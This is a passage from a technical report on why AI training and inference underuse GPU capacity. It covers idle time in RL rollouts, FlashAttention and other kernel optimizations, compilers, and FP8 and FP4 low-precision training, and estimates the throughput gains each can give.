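Speculative decoding uses the idle arithmetic capacity to generate tokens faster. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all of them in one pass, reading its weights once instead of once per token. It keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects. The usual acceptance rule preserves output quality, but the arithmetic spent on rejected guesses is wasted. This hardly matters with few users, but with many it takes capacity away from useful work. In *PAPI*'s (2025) analysis of a 30-billion-parameter model on an A100, multiplication by the weight matrices became compute-bound with 32 users once the draft was longer than six tokens.

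Cache compression reduces the data each user adds. Llama 2 70B already uses one form, grouped-query attention, in which eight attention heads share one set of keys and values. Without sharing, its cache would be eight times as large. Recasens and colleagues describe the accuracy as comparable to ordinary attention's, but a developer has to build the sharing into the model. A server can halve an existing model's cache by storing it in 8 bits rather than 16. Like quantizing weights, this can make the answers worse, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that naive quantization can degrade a model substantially.

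### Idle chips in reinforcement learning

Much of the training after pretraining is now mostly inference. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes many attempts, called rollouts, at a set of problems, a program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *Part II: ROLL Flash* (2025) reports that generating rollouts typically takes over 70% of total training time, and *Laminar* (2025) reports up to 83.1% on reasoning tasks.

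Rollouts are generated by decoding, which is memory-bound, and their uneven length reduces throughput further. One problem may take the model a few hundred tokens and another tens of thousands. In the simplest form of RL, the weights cannot change until every rollout is complete. As the shorter rollouts finish, the batches shrink, some GPUs go idle, and the rest read all their weights to generate only a few remaining answers. According to *Seer* (2025), this last stretch can take nearly half of the rollout time.

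Adding GPUs hardly shortens the wait for a long answer, because the model generates its tokens one after another. At 50 tokens per second, a 32,000-token answer takes almost 11 minutes however many GPUs are available. If rollouts take 70% of each training step and half of that time is spent waiting for the last few long answers, the cluster is mostly idle for 35% of the step. Eliminating that wait would make training about 1.5 times as fast.

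Two of these systems address the problem without changing what the model learns from. *RollPacker* (2025) collects the problems likely to need long answers and runs them together in a few long rounds, so that most rounds are short and have answers of similar length. Seer uses speculative decoding for the last unfinished answers, when the GPUs have spare compute. The large model keeps changing during training, so the draft model guesses less accurately unless it is updated too.

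Asynchronous training goes further by having one group of GPUs generate rollouts continuously while another trains on finished ones, so neither waits for the other. The drawback is that the data is stale, because by the time the training software uses a rollout, it has already updated the weights that produced it. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the delay into the time a rollout takes to generate and the time it then waits in a queue. A better scheduler can shorten the wait, but a long rollout is already stale when it finishes generating. The Laminar paper found that letting the data lag by one training step, a common compromise, was not enough to keep GPUs from waiting for the longest rollouts.

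If the data gets too old, the corrections become biased and training may become unstable or collapse. Seer and RollPacker, both from late 2025, report that many practitioners still preferred to wait for fresh data. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes asynchronous operation as increasingly common and proposes a weighting rule that limits the bias. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* reports better learning on six mathematics benchmarks than with unfiltered asynchronous training, while adding little or no time. These methods seem to reduce the harm from stale data, but the gain in rollouts per second is still an upper bound on the gain in effective compute. If asynchronous training handles 1.5 times as many rollouts per hour but needs 20% more of them to reach the same capability, effective compute rises by a factor of 1.25.

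### Idle capacity across whole fleets

Published figures for whole fleets are scarce and hard to compare. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* cites an internal memo that put MFU at about 11% at xAI, which had around 500,000 GPUs. A researcher at a rival company said that most competitors struggled to exceed 40%. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* puts Meta and Google at 43 to 46%, but its headline wrongly presents MFU as the share of chips in use. An MFU of 11% could mean that every chip is running badly optimized jobs, or that most chips are idle while researchers study the results of the last experiment.

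Live in the Future gives a figure of 5% average GPU utilization, which it attributes to Cast AI, a company that sells software for optimizing cloud clusters. The figure comes from ordinary companies' clusters that nobody had optimized, so it probably has little bearing on AI developers.

Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, published much better data. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers about 1,000 of its little-used inference services, which occupied some 4,000 GPUs. About 3,000 of those GPUs received no real requests; the company kept them ready for tests and for returning to older versions. For the 1,100 that did receive requests during an ordinary week, the engineers replayed the traffic under a simple rule that each service gives up its GPUs after a minute without requests. They calculated that the services could have lent 38% of their GPU time to other work under this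 rule, and 46% under a rule tuned to each service.

Those shares depend on getting the GPUs back quickly. At the one-minute setting, requests reclaimed a GPU about 99 times a day, and half the idle periods lasted no more than about a minute. Starting a large model from scratch took over four minutes, and with that delay less than 8% of the time was available to lend. Shi and colleagues instead kept the weights in the host computer's memory, so a model could resume in about four seconds. They describe their percentages as upper bounds, partly because they assumed unlimited work to fill the gaps. They also chose services for their low traffic, so a popular chatbot would have less idle GPU time to lend.

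DeepSeek's busy inference service used roughly 21% of the 16-bit peak of its active machines (about 10% of the 8-bit peak) on one day in February 2025. The 16-bit figure is half of what a good pretraining run achieves. This estimate is based on figures DeepSeek published, which Wenxuecity (2025) relays. The service produced 168 billion tokens that day and read 608 billion, of which 342 billion were already in a cache. The remaining 434 billion tokens required about 3.2 × 10²² FLOP, again excluding attention. The service used up to 278 machines, each with eight GPUs, but averaged 226.75 because the company moved machines to research and training at night. Had it kept all 278 on inference, 18% of their time would have been surplus.

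Idle GPUs are not always usable. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) cites a study of Alibaba's clusters that found plenty of idle GPUs, but they were scattered over many machines, lacked matching CPUs, were too far apart on the network, or were reserved. A large training job could not have run on them without a lot of rearranging.

### How much of this is within reach

Inference has more headroom than pretraining because several kinds of loss multiply. Suppose a service runs Llama 2 70B on the four H100s in the table, with 16 users per batch, 60% MBU and chips that are busy for half of the day. Raising MBU to 80% would increase output by a factor of 1.33, going from 16 to 64 users by 2.9, and keeping the chips busy for 80% of the day by 1.6. Only the MBU gain comes from faster kernels. Together, the three changes would yield about six times as much output, compared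 with the factor of 1.5 that seems reasonable for a large dense pretraining run.

In this example, each user would notice little difference, since the speed drops from 50 tokens per second to 47. But the batch can only grow if four times as many people are asking questions at once. With fixed demand, a company would have to serve the same users from fewer chips and find other work for the rest.

Companies that promise fast answers have to use smaller batches. Siavashi and colleagues write that production systems rarely decode for 25 or more users at a time because of latency targets. DeepSeek's figures imply larger batches, with about 50 answers in progress per GPU, but each user received only 20 to 22 tokens per second. A service that promises 100 tokens per second could not use such large batches on the same hardware, and it also needs spare chips for sudden peaks in demand.

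Work that no customer is waiting for, such as RL rollouts and overnight document processing, can use more of the headroom because it tolerates large batches and interruptions. It can run on capacity that online services leave idle. On a single eight-GPU machine, Shi and colleagues ran such work on the owner's idle capacity, paused it whenever the owner's requests returned, and resumed it later. This produced 22% more tokens than cancelling and restarting the work, with no change in the median delay for the owner's users. They have not yet tested the method end to end with RL rollouts.

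New models and chips create further gaps between possible and actual throughput, some of them short-lived. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a hundredfold improvement in serving performance within 26 days of the model's release. The gain was that large mostly because the software ran so badly on the first day.

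## How better kernels and compilers raise throughput

Engineers usually speed up a kernel by changing how the chip carries out the mathematics, without changing the mathematics itself. The best-documented example is FlashAttention, a kernel for the attention operation. Tri Dao and colleagues released it in 2022 for NVIDIA's A100, and it has needed a major rewrite for each generation of NVIDIA's data-centre chips since.

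### Tiling and fusion

Tiling cuts down on trips to memory. To multiply two large matrices, a kernel computes the result one square tile at a time. For a tile with T numbers on a side, a streaming multiprocessor repeatedly loads a T-by-T chunk of each input matrix and multiplies the two. In 16-bit numbers, each pair of chunks takes up 4T² bytes and yields 2T³ FLOP:

$$\text{intensity} = \frac{2T^3}{4T^2} = \frac{T}{2} \text{ FLOP per byte}$$

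Doubling the side of the tile therefore halves the traffic for the same arithmetic. The size of the on-chip memory limits how large the tile can be. A 128-by-128 chunk takes up 32 kilobytes, and each streaming multiprocessor on an H100 has 228 kilobytes of shared memory, enough for seven chunks.

Fusing several operations into one kernel also reduces memory transfers. Suppose a model adds a constant to every number in a matrix, applies a simple function and scales the result. Three separate kernels would each read the matrix from high-bandwidth memory and write it back, for a total of six transfers. A fused kernel reads and writes the matrix only once, and because these operations are memory-bound, it runs about three times as fast. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) point out in *FlashAttention* that the benefit is smaller in training, because the backward pass needs the intermediate values and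 a simple fused kernel still has to write them to memory.

Attention is harder to fuse. For a text of N tokens, it compares every token with every other to produce an N-by-N matrix of scores. An operation called softmax then turns each row into weights that add up to one, and each token's output is a weighted average of numbers, called values, that belong to the tokens. Standard code wrote the scores to memory, read them back for the softmax, then wrote out the weights and read those back too. In one layer of a GPT-2 model with 16 attention heads, processing 64 texts of 1,024 tokens each, the scores take up 2.1 gigabytes, and so do the weights.

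Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in the row, so it seems to need the whole row at once. FlashAttention avoids this with an existing technique called online softmax. The kernel goes through the row in blocks and keeps a running maximum m, a running sum ℓ and a running output o. For each new block of scores s with values v, it computes

$$m' = \max(m, \max_j s_j), \qquad \ell' = e^{m - m'}\ell + \sum_j e^{s_j - m'}, \qquad o' = e^{m - m'}o + \sum_j e^{s_j - m'}v_j$$

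After the last block, o divided by ℓ is the exact answer. Subtracting the maximum keeps the exponentials from growing too large for the number format. If the first block has scores of 1 and 3, the maximum is 3 and the sum ℓ is e⁻² + 1 = 1.135. If the next score is 5, the kernel multiplies the old sum by e⁻² and adds 1, which gives 1.154, the same as if it had processed all three scores together.

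The kernel can now keep each block on the chip while using it, so the N-by-N matrix never goes to high-bandwidth memory. It recomputes the scores for the backward pass instead of storing them. In the GPT-2 example on an A100, Dao and colleagues counted 13% more arithmetic than in the standard code, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Recomputation saves time here because reading the matrix back would take longer, whereas recomputing whole layers slows training, as the 175-billion-parameter experiment showed.

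### Overlapping memory movement with arithmetic

The first FlashAttention reached 25 to 40% of the A100's peak, while good matrix multiplication kernels reached 80 to 90%. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) attributed most of the gap to how the kernel divided its work. The kernel assigned each attention head of each text to a single streaming multiprocessor. Batches of long texts contain few texts, so some of the A100's 108 multiprocessors were idle. Version 2 also divided each text among multiprocessors, and it did less arithmetic outside the matrix multiplications because the A100 does that arithmetic at a sixteenth of the speed of matrix multiplication. The new kernel reached up to 73% of peak in the forward pass and up to 63% in the backward pass.

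FlashAttention-2 reached only about 35% of peak throughput on the H100. The H100 can copy data and multiply matrices in the background while a multiprocessor does other work, but FlashAttention-2 mostly finished one step before starting the next. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) divides the kernel's threads into producers, which only fetch the next blocks into a ring of buffers, and consumers, which do the calculations. If fetching a block takes less time than processing one, only the first fetch causes a delay. Overlapping two tasks can at most double the speed, and only when both take equally long.

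Version 3 also overlaps two kinds of arithmetic. An H100 can do 989 teraFLOP/s of matrix multiplication but only 3.9 trillion exponentials per second. Attention with a common head size needs one exponential for every 512 FLOP of matrix multiplication, so the exponentials take half as long as the multiplications. Doing them one after the other would limit the kernel to two thirds of peak. Instead, two groups of threads take turns, with one calculating exponentials while the other multiplies matrices on the Tensor Cores. In one test, this raised throughput from 570 to between 620 and 640 teraFLOP/s. Version 3's highest throughput was 740 teraFLOP/s, or 75% of peak, and its forward pass ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as version 2's.

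### How new chips reopen the gap

The B200 belongs to NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell. Each of its streaming multiprocessors does twice as much matrix multiplication per cycle as one in the H100, but the exponential units and shared memory are no faster. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues calculated in *FlashAttention-4* that the exponentials for a typical tile now take as long as the matrix multiplications, 1,024 cycles each. In the backward pass, shared-memory traffic takes 3,328 cycles and the multiplications take 2,560. FlashAttention-3 could not run on the B200 because Blackwell does not support the H100's matrix instructions.

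Version 4 calculates 10 to 25% of the exponentials with a polynomial approximation on the general-purpose arithmetic units, which would otherwise be partly idle. It also skips most of the rescaling in the online softmax by correcting the running sum only when a new maximum would change it by a factor of more than 256, and leaving smaller corrections to the final division. These and other changes brought it to 1,613 teraFLOP/s, or 71% of peak.

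| Kernel | Chip | Best throughput | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-2 | A100 | 230 teraFLOP/s | 73% |
| FlashAttention-2 | H100 | 335 teraFLOP/s | about 35% |
| FlashAttention-3 | H100 | 740 teraFLOP/s | 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 | B200 | 1,613 teraFLOP/s | 71% |

Attention throughput and the chips' peak throughput both rose sevenfold between the first and last rows of the table, so the kernel rewrites kept utilization at its 2023 level. Without them, H100 owners would have had half the attention throughput. Multiplying the H100's doubling by a similar gain on the next chip would overestimate future utilization, because each new chip generation cancels part of the previous gain.

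How soon kernels are rewritten for new hardware matters, however. In July 2023, Dao predicted that the H100's new instructions would speed up attention by another factor of 1.5 to 2, and Shah and colleagues published a kernel that achieved this a year later. A team that could have written that kernel immediately would have had that advantage for a year.

Differences within a generation can also require new code. *MpFA* (2026) notes that attention kernels for Blackwell's consumer chips cannot fully use the data-centre version, which has an extra on-chip memory for the results of matrix multiplication. The GB300, a later Blackwell chip, has exponential units twice as fast as the B200's. Engineers chose version 4's share of approximated exponentials by testing on the B200, so they would need to retune it for the GB300.

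Once experts have tuned a kernel for a chip, further gains are smaller. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports an average gain of 7.3% over version 4 of FlashAttention on the B200. One change replaces the running maximum with a fixed number, which removes the rescaling. In the form of attention that language models use, where each token draws only on earlier ones, the backward pass was 8.0% faster but the forward pass was 1.5% slower. If attention takes 20% of a training step, a 7.3% gain would speed up the step by only 1.4%.

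### Persistent kernels and megakernels

An ordinary kernel starts a new group of threads for each tile. Each group prepares its memory, loads its first data, does the arithmetic and writes out the result, and the Tensor Cores may be idle before and after the arithmetic. A persistent kernel starts only as many groups as the chip can run at once, and each group works through a list of tiles. The kernel can then load data for the next tile while it writes out the previous tile's result. Stashuk and colleagues schedule their attention kernel this way.

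A megakernel runs all of a model's layers in a single launch. This removes the launch delays between operations and the idle time at the end of each one. Suppose a matrix multiplication has 140 equal tiles and the chip has 132 streaming multiprocessors. In the second round, eight multiprocessors process the remaining tiles while 124 are idle, so almost half the capacity over the two rounds goes unused. With separate kernels, the next operation normally waits for those eight tiles to finish. In a megakernel, the idle multiprocessors can start on any tiles of the next operation whose inputs are ready.

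Megakernels are difficult to write because the programmer has to track which tiles depend on which others and fit operations with different needs into the same on-chip memory. Megakernels help most when individual operations are short, as in decoding for a single user, and least in large training runs, where each operation keeps the chip busy for longer.

CUDA Graphs remove much of the launch delay with less effort, but they don't remove the idle time at the end of each kernel. In an earlier round of training benchmarks, NVIDIA put the whole forward and backward pass of a language model into one graph instead of one per layer. Its engineers called lower CPU overhead critical on Blackwell, since a faster GPU finishes each kernel sooner and leaves the CPU less time to launch the next.

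### Compilers and autotuners

Few programmers can write kernels like FlashAttention, and compilers do part of the work for the rest. XLA and PyTorch's built-in compiler, torch.compile, generate fused kernels from a model's Python code. Triton is a language that gives programmers more control. They describe what happens to one tile, and Triton's compiler handles details such as memory allocation and coordination between threads. Autotuners generate many versions of a kernel with different tile sizes and other settings, time each on the actual chip and keep the fastest.

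Red Hat's *From hand-tuned to generated* (2026) compares these tools on three operations and four GPUs from two manufacturers. In matrix multiplication, torch.compile consistently matched or beat handwritten Triton code. On one data-centre GPU, a normalization kernel written in Helion, a newer language with a more extensive autotuner, achieved about 60% more memory bandwidth than the Triton version. But the full set of Helion tests took hours of tuning, and on one consumer GPU Helion's fused kernel ran at 27 teraFLOP/s while the others exceeded 150. The handwritten code came from Triton's tutorials with few changes, so the paper compares compilers with an ordinary engineer's first attempt.

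Compilers still produce slower kernels than experts do, at least on new hardware. On the B200, the expert-written FlashAttention-4 was up to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton version and up to 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of ready-made kernels. NVIDIA has since added many of the same techniques to cuDNN and largely closed the gap between it and FlashAttention-4.

One reason is that a compiler applies only the transformations its developers have given it. Fusing simple operations is a standard transformation, but replacing softmax with its online form changes the algebra of the calculation, so somebody has to supply that rule first. Another reason is that standard Triton hides many of the hardware controls that version 4 depends on. Stashuk and colleagues wrote their faster kernel in TLX, an extension of Triton that exposes more of these controls, so the gap probably came more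 from what programmers could express than from the quality of the generated code. The expertise still came from people, including Jay Shah, who also worked on versions 3 and 4.

Autotuning can also improve the final translation into machine instructions. NVIDIA's CompileIQ, released with CUDA 13.3, searches compiler settings that programmers normally can't change, such as how the compiler allocates registers or orders instructions. It starts with random configurations, compiles and times the kernel with each, then combines and mutates the best to produce the next generation. An example on NVIDIA's page uses 20 generations of 32 candidates, or up to 640 trials for a single kernel.

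NVIDIA reports that Meta gained up to 15% on some Triton and Helion kernels with this tool. The figure is a best case from an AI-generated summary of the page that cites a conference talk, so it is weak evidence of the typical gain. A 15% speedup of a kernel that takes a quarter of the running time would make the whole job 3.4% faster.

### Overlapping communication with computation

NVIDIA's training software works on two micro-batches at once to keep the chips computing while tokens move between experts. The chips compute one micro-batch's forward pass while exchanging tokens for the other's backward pass, and then the two micro-batches swap roles. The software can also postpone the part of the backward pass that calculates corrections to the weights, since no other layer depends on the result, and run it during a transfer.

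A matrix multiplication that occupies the whole chip can hold up the communication kernels, as Reflection's normalization kernel did. NVIDIA's newer matrix kernels therefore let engineers reserve a few multiprocessors for other work. NVIDIA used this feature, CUDA Graphs and a higher priority for communication to hide nearly all of the token exchange in its 2026 benchmark of DeepSeek-V3. Training ran 8% faster than with the previous version of the scheme. NVIDIA says the switches in its GB300 racks can also help by adding up partial results as the data passes through them.

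### From kernel speedups to end-to-end speedups

FlashAttention-2 was about twice as fast as the first version, but Dao's training tests show much smaller gains for whole models, as Amdahl's law would suggest. With texts of 2,000 tokens, throughput for a 1.3-billion-parameter model rose from 189 to 196 teraFLOP/s per GPU, or 4%. With texts of 8,000 tokens, where attention takes a larger share of the time, it rose from 170 to 220, or 29%.

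The gains from NVIDIA's fused kernels for mixture-of-experts models vary more widely. These kernels combine the experts' matrix multiplications with two memory-bound steps that usually follow: applying a simple function and converting the result to a lower-precision format. NVIDIA's *Boosting MoE Training Throughput with Advanced Fusion Kernels* gives kernel speedups of 1.3 to 2 times. The end-to-end gain was about 8% for DeepSeek-V3 and 93% for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. The GPT-OSS model was probably the 20-billion-parameter version, which MLCommons (2026) added to its MLPerf training benchmarks.

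The 8% gain for DeepSeek-V3 fits Amdahl's law. Kernels that became 1.3 to 2 times as fast would produce it if they had taken 15 to 32% of the original step. For GPT-OSS, even kernels that became twice as fast would have to have taken 96% of the step to explain the gain. That is implausible because the model also spends time on attention and communication, so something besides faster kernels must have contributed.

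The most likely explanation is that the CPU no longer has to intervene during each step. In these models, the router determines during the step how many tokens go to each expert. Under the older method, the CPU had to wait for the GPU to send these numbers before launching a correctly sized matrix multiplication for each expert. The new kernels read the numbers from the GPU's own memory, and one kernel can handle all the experts on a chip. This let NVIDIA's engineers record the entire step as one CUDA graph. The 8% and 93% both include this change.

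Removing the CPU from the loop helps a small model more. Suppose the CPU needs 10 microseconds to launch each kernel. If a kernel runs for 50 microseconds, the CPU can prepare the next one before it finishes, so the GPU is never idle. If it runs for 5 microseconds, the GPU is idle half the time, and eliminating the launches doubles throughput even though no kernel runs faster. DeepSeek-V3 has more than 30 times as many parameters as the smaller GPT-OSS model, so its kernels probably run for much longer. NVIDIA doesn't explain why GPT-OSS gained more, and a less carefully tuned starting point could account for part of the difference.

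The 8% is therefore the better estimate of how much a large training run gains from such kernels. Research experiments on small models may gain more, if nobody has already dealt with their CPU overhead.

Small gains can compound. On GB300 chips, NVIDIA's throughput for DeepSeek-V3 rose from 1,298 to 1,648 teraFLOP/s per GPU in three months, a factor of 1.27. Fused kernels and CUDA graphs contributed about 8%, and better overlap another 8%. Changes to the router and the token exchange added 5%, although they included a fivefold speedup of the router's kernels. Balancing the pipeline added 4%. These gains multiply to 1.27, but the exact match is partly luck, because NVIDIA also moved attention to 8-bit arithmetic and didn't say how much that contributed.

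The new figure is about 73% of the 16-bit peak that Reflection used for the same chip. But much of the arithmetic ran in 8 bits, where the peak is about twice as high, so there is still room for improvement.

A dense model gained a similar amount from software. Lambda's *MLPerf Training v6.0* reports that training Llama 3.1 8B on the same GB300 system took 14.25 minutes in one round of the benchmark and 11.59 in the next, a 1.23-fold speedup. Lambda rents out GPUs and NVIDIA sells them, so both had reason to tune their software closely to the benchmark, and an ordinary training run might gain less. Both also measured their gains on fairly new chips, and the history of FlashAttention suggests that such gains shrink as the software matures.

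## How lower numerical precision raises throughput

Using fewer bits per number raises a chip's peak throughput, while better kernels bring a job closer to that peak. A training run at 40% of the chip's 16-bit peak can become at most 2.5 times as fast if it stays in 16-bit arithmetic. The limit rises to five times if the run switches to 8-bit arithmetic on a chip whose 8-bit peak is twice as high. But fewer bits also mean larger rounding errors, which can make the model worse or cause training to fail.

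### Number formats and block scaling

Floating-point formats work like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, several hold the exponent (a power of two), and the rest hold the mantissa, the digits that the power of two multiplies. More exponent bits widen the range of a format, and more mantissa bits bring neighbouring values closer together. Here is the number 2.7 in three formats:

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Spacing of values near 2.7 | 2.7 becomes | Error |
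|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.016 | 2.703 | 0.1% |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 0.25 | 2.75 | 1.9% |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 11% |

FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Software therefore has to rescale numbers into this range before rounding them. A single scale for a whole matrix works badly, because one very large number would make most of the others round to zero. Block scaling instead gives each small group of numbers its own scale.

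NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, scales numbers in blocks of 16, normally so that the largest number in each block becomes 6. Suppose a block contains 2.7 and its largest number is 12. Each number is divided by 2, so 2.7 becomes 1.35, rounds to 1.5, and converts back to 3. If the largest number is 72, each number is divided by 12, so 2.7 becomes 0.225 and rounds to zero.

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a report by NVIDIA, compares NVFP4 with MXFP4, an open standard that uses blocks of 32 numbers and allows only powers of two as scales. These coarser scales can leave part of the 4-bit range unused. A block whose largest number is 6.2 needs a scale of 2, which turns 6.2 into 3.1, so no number in the block uses the values 4 or 6. NVFP4 stores its block scales in FP8, which allows finer steps but covers a narrower range, so it adds a 32-bit scale for the whole matrix. With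 the block scales included, NVFP4 uses 4.5 bits per number and MXFP4 uses 4.25.

### More arithmetic and less memory traffic

Halving the number of bits per value roughly doubles a chip's peak arithmetic throughput if the chip has matrix units for the narrower format. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the FP8 peak is twice the BF16 peak. The FP4 peak is four times the BF16 peak on the GB200 and six times on the GB300.

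Halving the bits per value also halves memory traffic, which matters most in decoding. In the earlier example of Llama 2 70B serving a single user on four H100s at full memory bandwidth, storing the weights in NVFP4 would shrink them from 140 to about 39 gigabytes and cut the time per token from 10.5 to 3.0 milliseconds. With 64 users, the time would fall only from 16.9 to 9.4 milliseconds, because the 86 gigabytes of key-value cache would still be stored in 16 bits.

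### FP8 training in DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, was the first large open model trained in FP8. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), nearly all the matrix multiplications in the model's linear layers, which multiply data by weights, used FP8 in both the forward and backward passes. DeepSeek kept attention, normalization, the router, and the input and output layers in BF16 or 32-bit formats. It also kept a high-precision master copy of the weights, because a single training step changes most weights by less than the spacing between FP8 values.

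DeepSeek scaled the data in groups of 128 numbers and the weights in blocks of 128 by 128. Its H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, keep only about 14 bits of the running total when they add up FP8 products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's kernel therefore moved the total to the general-purpose arithmetic units after every 128 products and continued the sum there in 32 bits.

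To check the effect on quality, DeepSeek trained two smaller models, with 16 and 230 billion parameters, on about a trillion tokens each. Their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, stayed within 0.25% of the loss in BF16. The technical report claims only a theoretical doubling of speed. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that applying so many scales added a large overhead, and recommends that chipmakers build block scaling into the matrix units, a feature Blackwell has.

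*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) cites DeepSeek's custom kernels as evidence that earlier FP8 methods were too unstable to save money. FP8 has since become common, but its higher peak throughput doesn't guarantee faster training, as Meta's throughput with Llama 4 Behemoth shows.

### Pretraining in 4 bits

In 2025, NVIDIA reported training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4. Training diverged (the loss rose instead of falling) when every linear layer used 4 bits, so NVIDIA kept 16% of these layers in BF16, mostly near the end of the network, and added three other safeguards.

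One safeguard is stochastic rounding of the gradients, the corrections calculated in the backward pass. Ordinary rounding always turns 2.7 into 3, and such errors can add up over many steps. Stochastic rounding gives 3 in 70% of cases and 2 in the other 30%, so the average is still 2.7. Another safeguard, the Hadamard transform, spreads outliers over their neighbours. In its simplest form, it replaces a pair such as 8 and 0 with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, which gives 5.7 and 5.7. If the kernel transforms both matrices, the transforms cancel out in their product. The last safeguard is to scale the weights in square blocks, so that the forward and backward passes use the same rounded weights.

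The loss stayed within 1% of an FP8 run's for most of training, then the gap widened to slightly more than 1.5% at the end. Benchmark scores were similar, with 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the FP8 run. The average on coding tasks was lower, at 56.7% against 59.5%. The report has no speed measurements. NVIDIA's later white paper, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), notes that the earlier work had only simulated 4-bit rounding around 16-bit multiplications.

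NVIDIA has since trained much larger models with real 4-bit kernels. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model trained on 25 trillion tokens. By the end of training, about 7% of its parameters had gradients of exactly zero, and NVIDIA's tests on a smaller model suggest that NVFP4 had rounded many tiny gradients to zero. When NVIDIA tried switching to 8 bits late in training, the loss improved but the benchmark scores did not, so it finished the run in NVFP4.

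*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the method to a model with 550 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. NVIDIA estimated the loss gap by switching copies of the partly trained model to BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and found an average gap below 0.4%. This may understate the true gap, because each copy started from weights already trained with NVFP4.

The Ultra run also diverged twice. NVIDIA traced the first divergence, after about 8 trillion tokens, to a separate speed optimization that added up some gradients in BF16 instead of 32 bits. It never found the cause of the second, at around 16 trillion tokens. Switching everything to BF16 didn't help, so 4-bit rounding at that point probably wasn't the cause, but the test doesn't rule out damage from earlier rounding. NVIDIA avoided the divergence by lowering the learning rate (the size of each correction) early, and it shortened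 the planned run.

*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) combined the best parts of several methods and reduced the gap by a further 0.24 to 0.36 percentage points. Training an 8-billion-parameter model with the combined method still diverged after 300 billion tokens with no layers left in BF16.

| Model | Training tokens | Final loss gap | Compared with | Source |
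|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12B | 10 trillion | slightly above 1.5% | FP8 run | *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* |
| 8B | 1 trillion | below 1.2% | BF16 run | Agrusa and colleagues |
| 30B, mixture of experts | 1 trillion | below 0.81% | BF16 run | Agrusa and colleagues |
| 550B, mixture of experts | 20 trillion | below 0.4% (during training) | short BF16 branches | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |

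Agrusa and colleagues also found that the ranking of methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better at first. Processing 300 billion tokens takes about 3,000 GPU-hours at the 27,600 tokens per second that one GPU reached in another 8-billion-parameter test. Timing a new kernel takes seconds, so engineers or AI systems can try far more kernels than number formats.

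### Measured speed

A fourfold increase in peak arithmetic throughput has produced much smaller gains in training speed. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, an 8-billion-parameter model processed 18,800 tokens per second per GPU in BF16, 27,600 with NVIDIA's standard NVFP4 software (1.47 times the BF16 speed), and 37,900 with the fastest custom version (2.0 times). *Quartet II* (2026) reports speedups that grow with model size, from 1.48 times at 3.3 billion parameters to 1.68 times at 11 billion. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), which describes a complete training run for a small model, reports a gain of only about 20%.

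Amdahl's law explains much of the shortfall. Suppose matrix multiplications take 70% of a BF16 step, and engineers move 85% of that work to FP4, where it runs four times as fast. The step then takes 55% of its original time, a speedup of 1.8 times. If converting numbers to FP4 adds 10% of the original step time, the speedup falls to 1.5 times.

Conversion is slow because it is memory-bound. The chip reads the 16-bit numbers, finds the largest in each block and writes out the 4-bit versions, while the Tensor Cores may be idle. NVFP4's matrix-wide scale adds a delay because the kernel can't start rounding until the largest number in the whole matrix has been found. The backward pass also multiplies the same data along its other dimension, which usually requires a second 4-bit copy grouped into different blocks. Fused kernels like those described earlier avoid some of this memory traffic, and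 the custom kernels in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* write both copies at once.

The safeguards also take time. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that dropping the Hadamard transform and moving the last BF16 layers to FP4 raised throughput by 21% on one GB200. That test excluded communication between chips, so the gain in a large run would probably be smaller.

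Benchmark records are a poor guide to how much FP4 alone speeds up training. NVIDIA trained Llama 3.1 405B to a set quality in 10 minutes, 2.7 times as fast as its previous Blackwell record. But that run used 5,120 GPUs, and a run with the same software on 2,560 GPUs took 18.79 minutes. Lambda's *MLPerf Training v5.1* claims that FP4 was 13% faster than FP8 on a smaller model, but its table lists a longer time for FP4.

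### What a small loss gap costs

Making up for a 1% loss gap can take far more than 1% extra compute, because text is partly unpredictable and training can reduce only the avoidable part of the loss. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.00, of which 1.70 is unavoidable, and each doubling of compute removes 10% of the rest. These round numbers are roughly in line with a widely used 2022 scaling law, a formula for how loss falls as models and datasets grow. A 1% gap adds 0.02 to the avoidable 0.30, and making up for it would take about 1.5 times the compute, which would cancel the speedup from standard NVFP4 software. A 0.4% gap would take about 1.2 times the compute.

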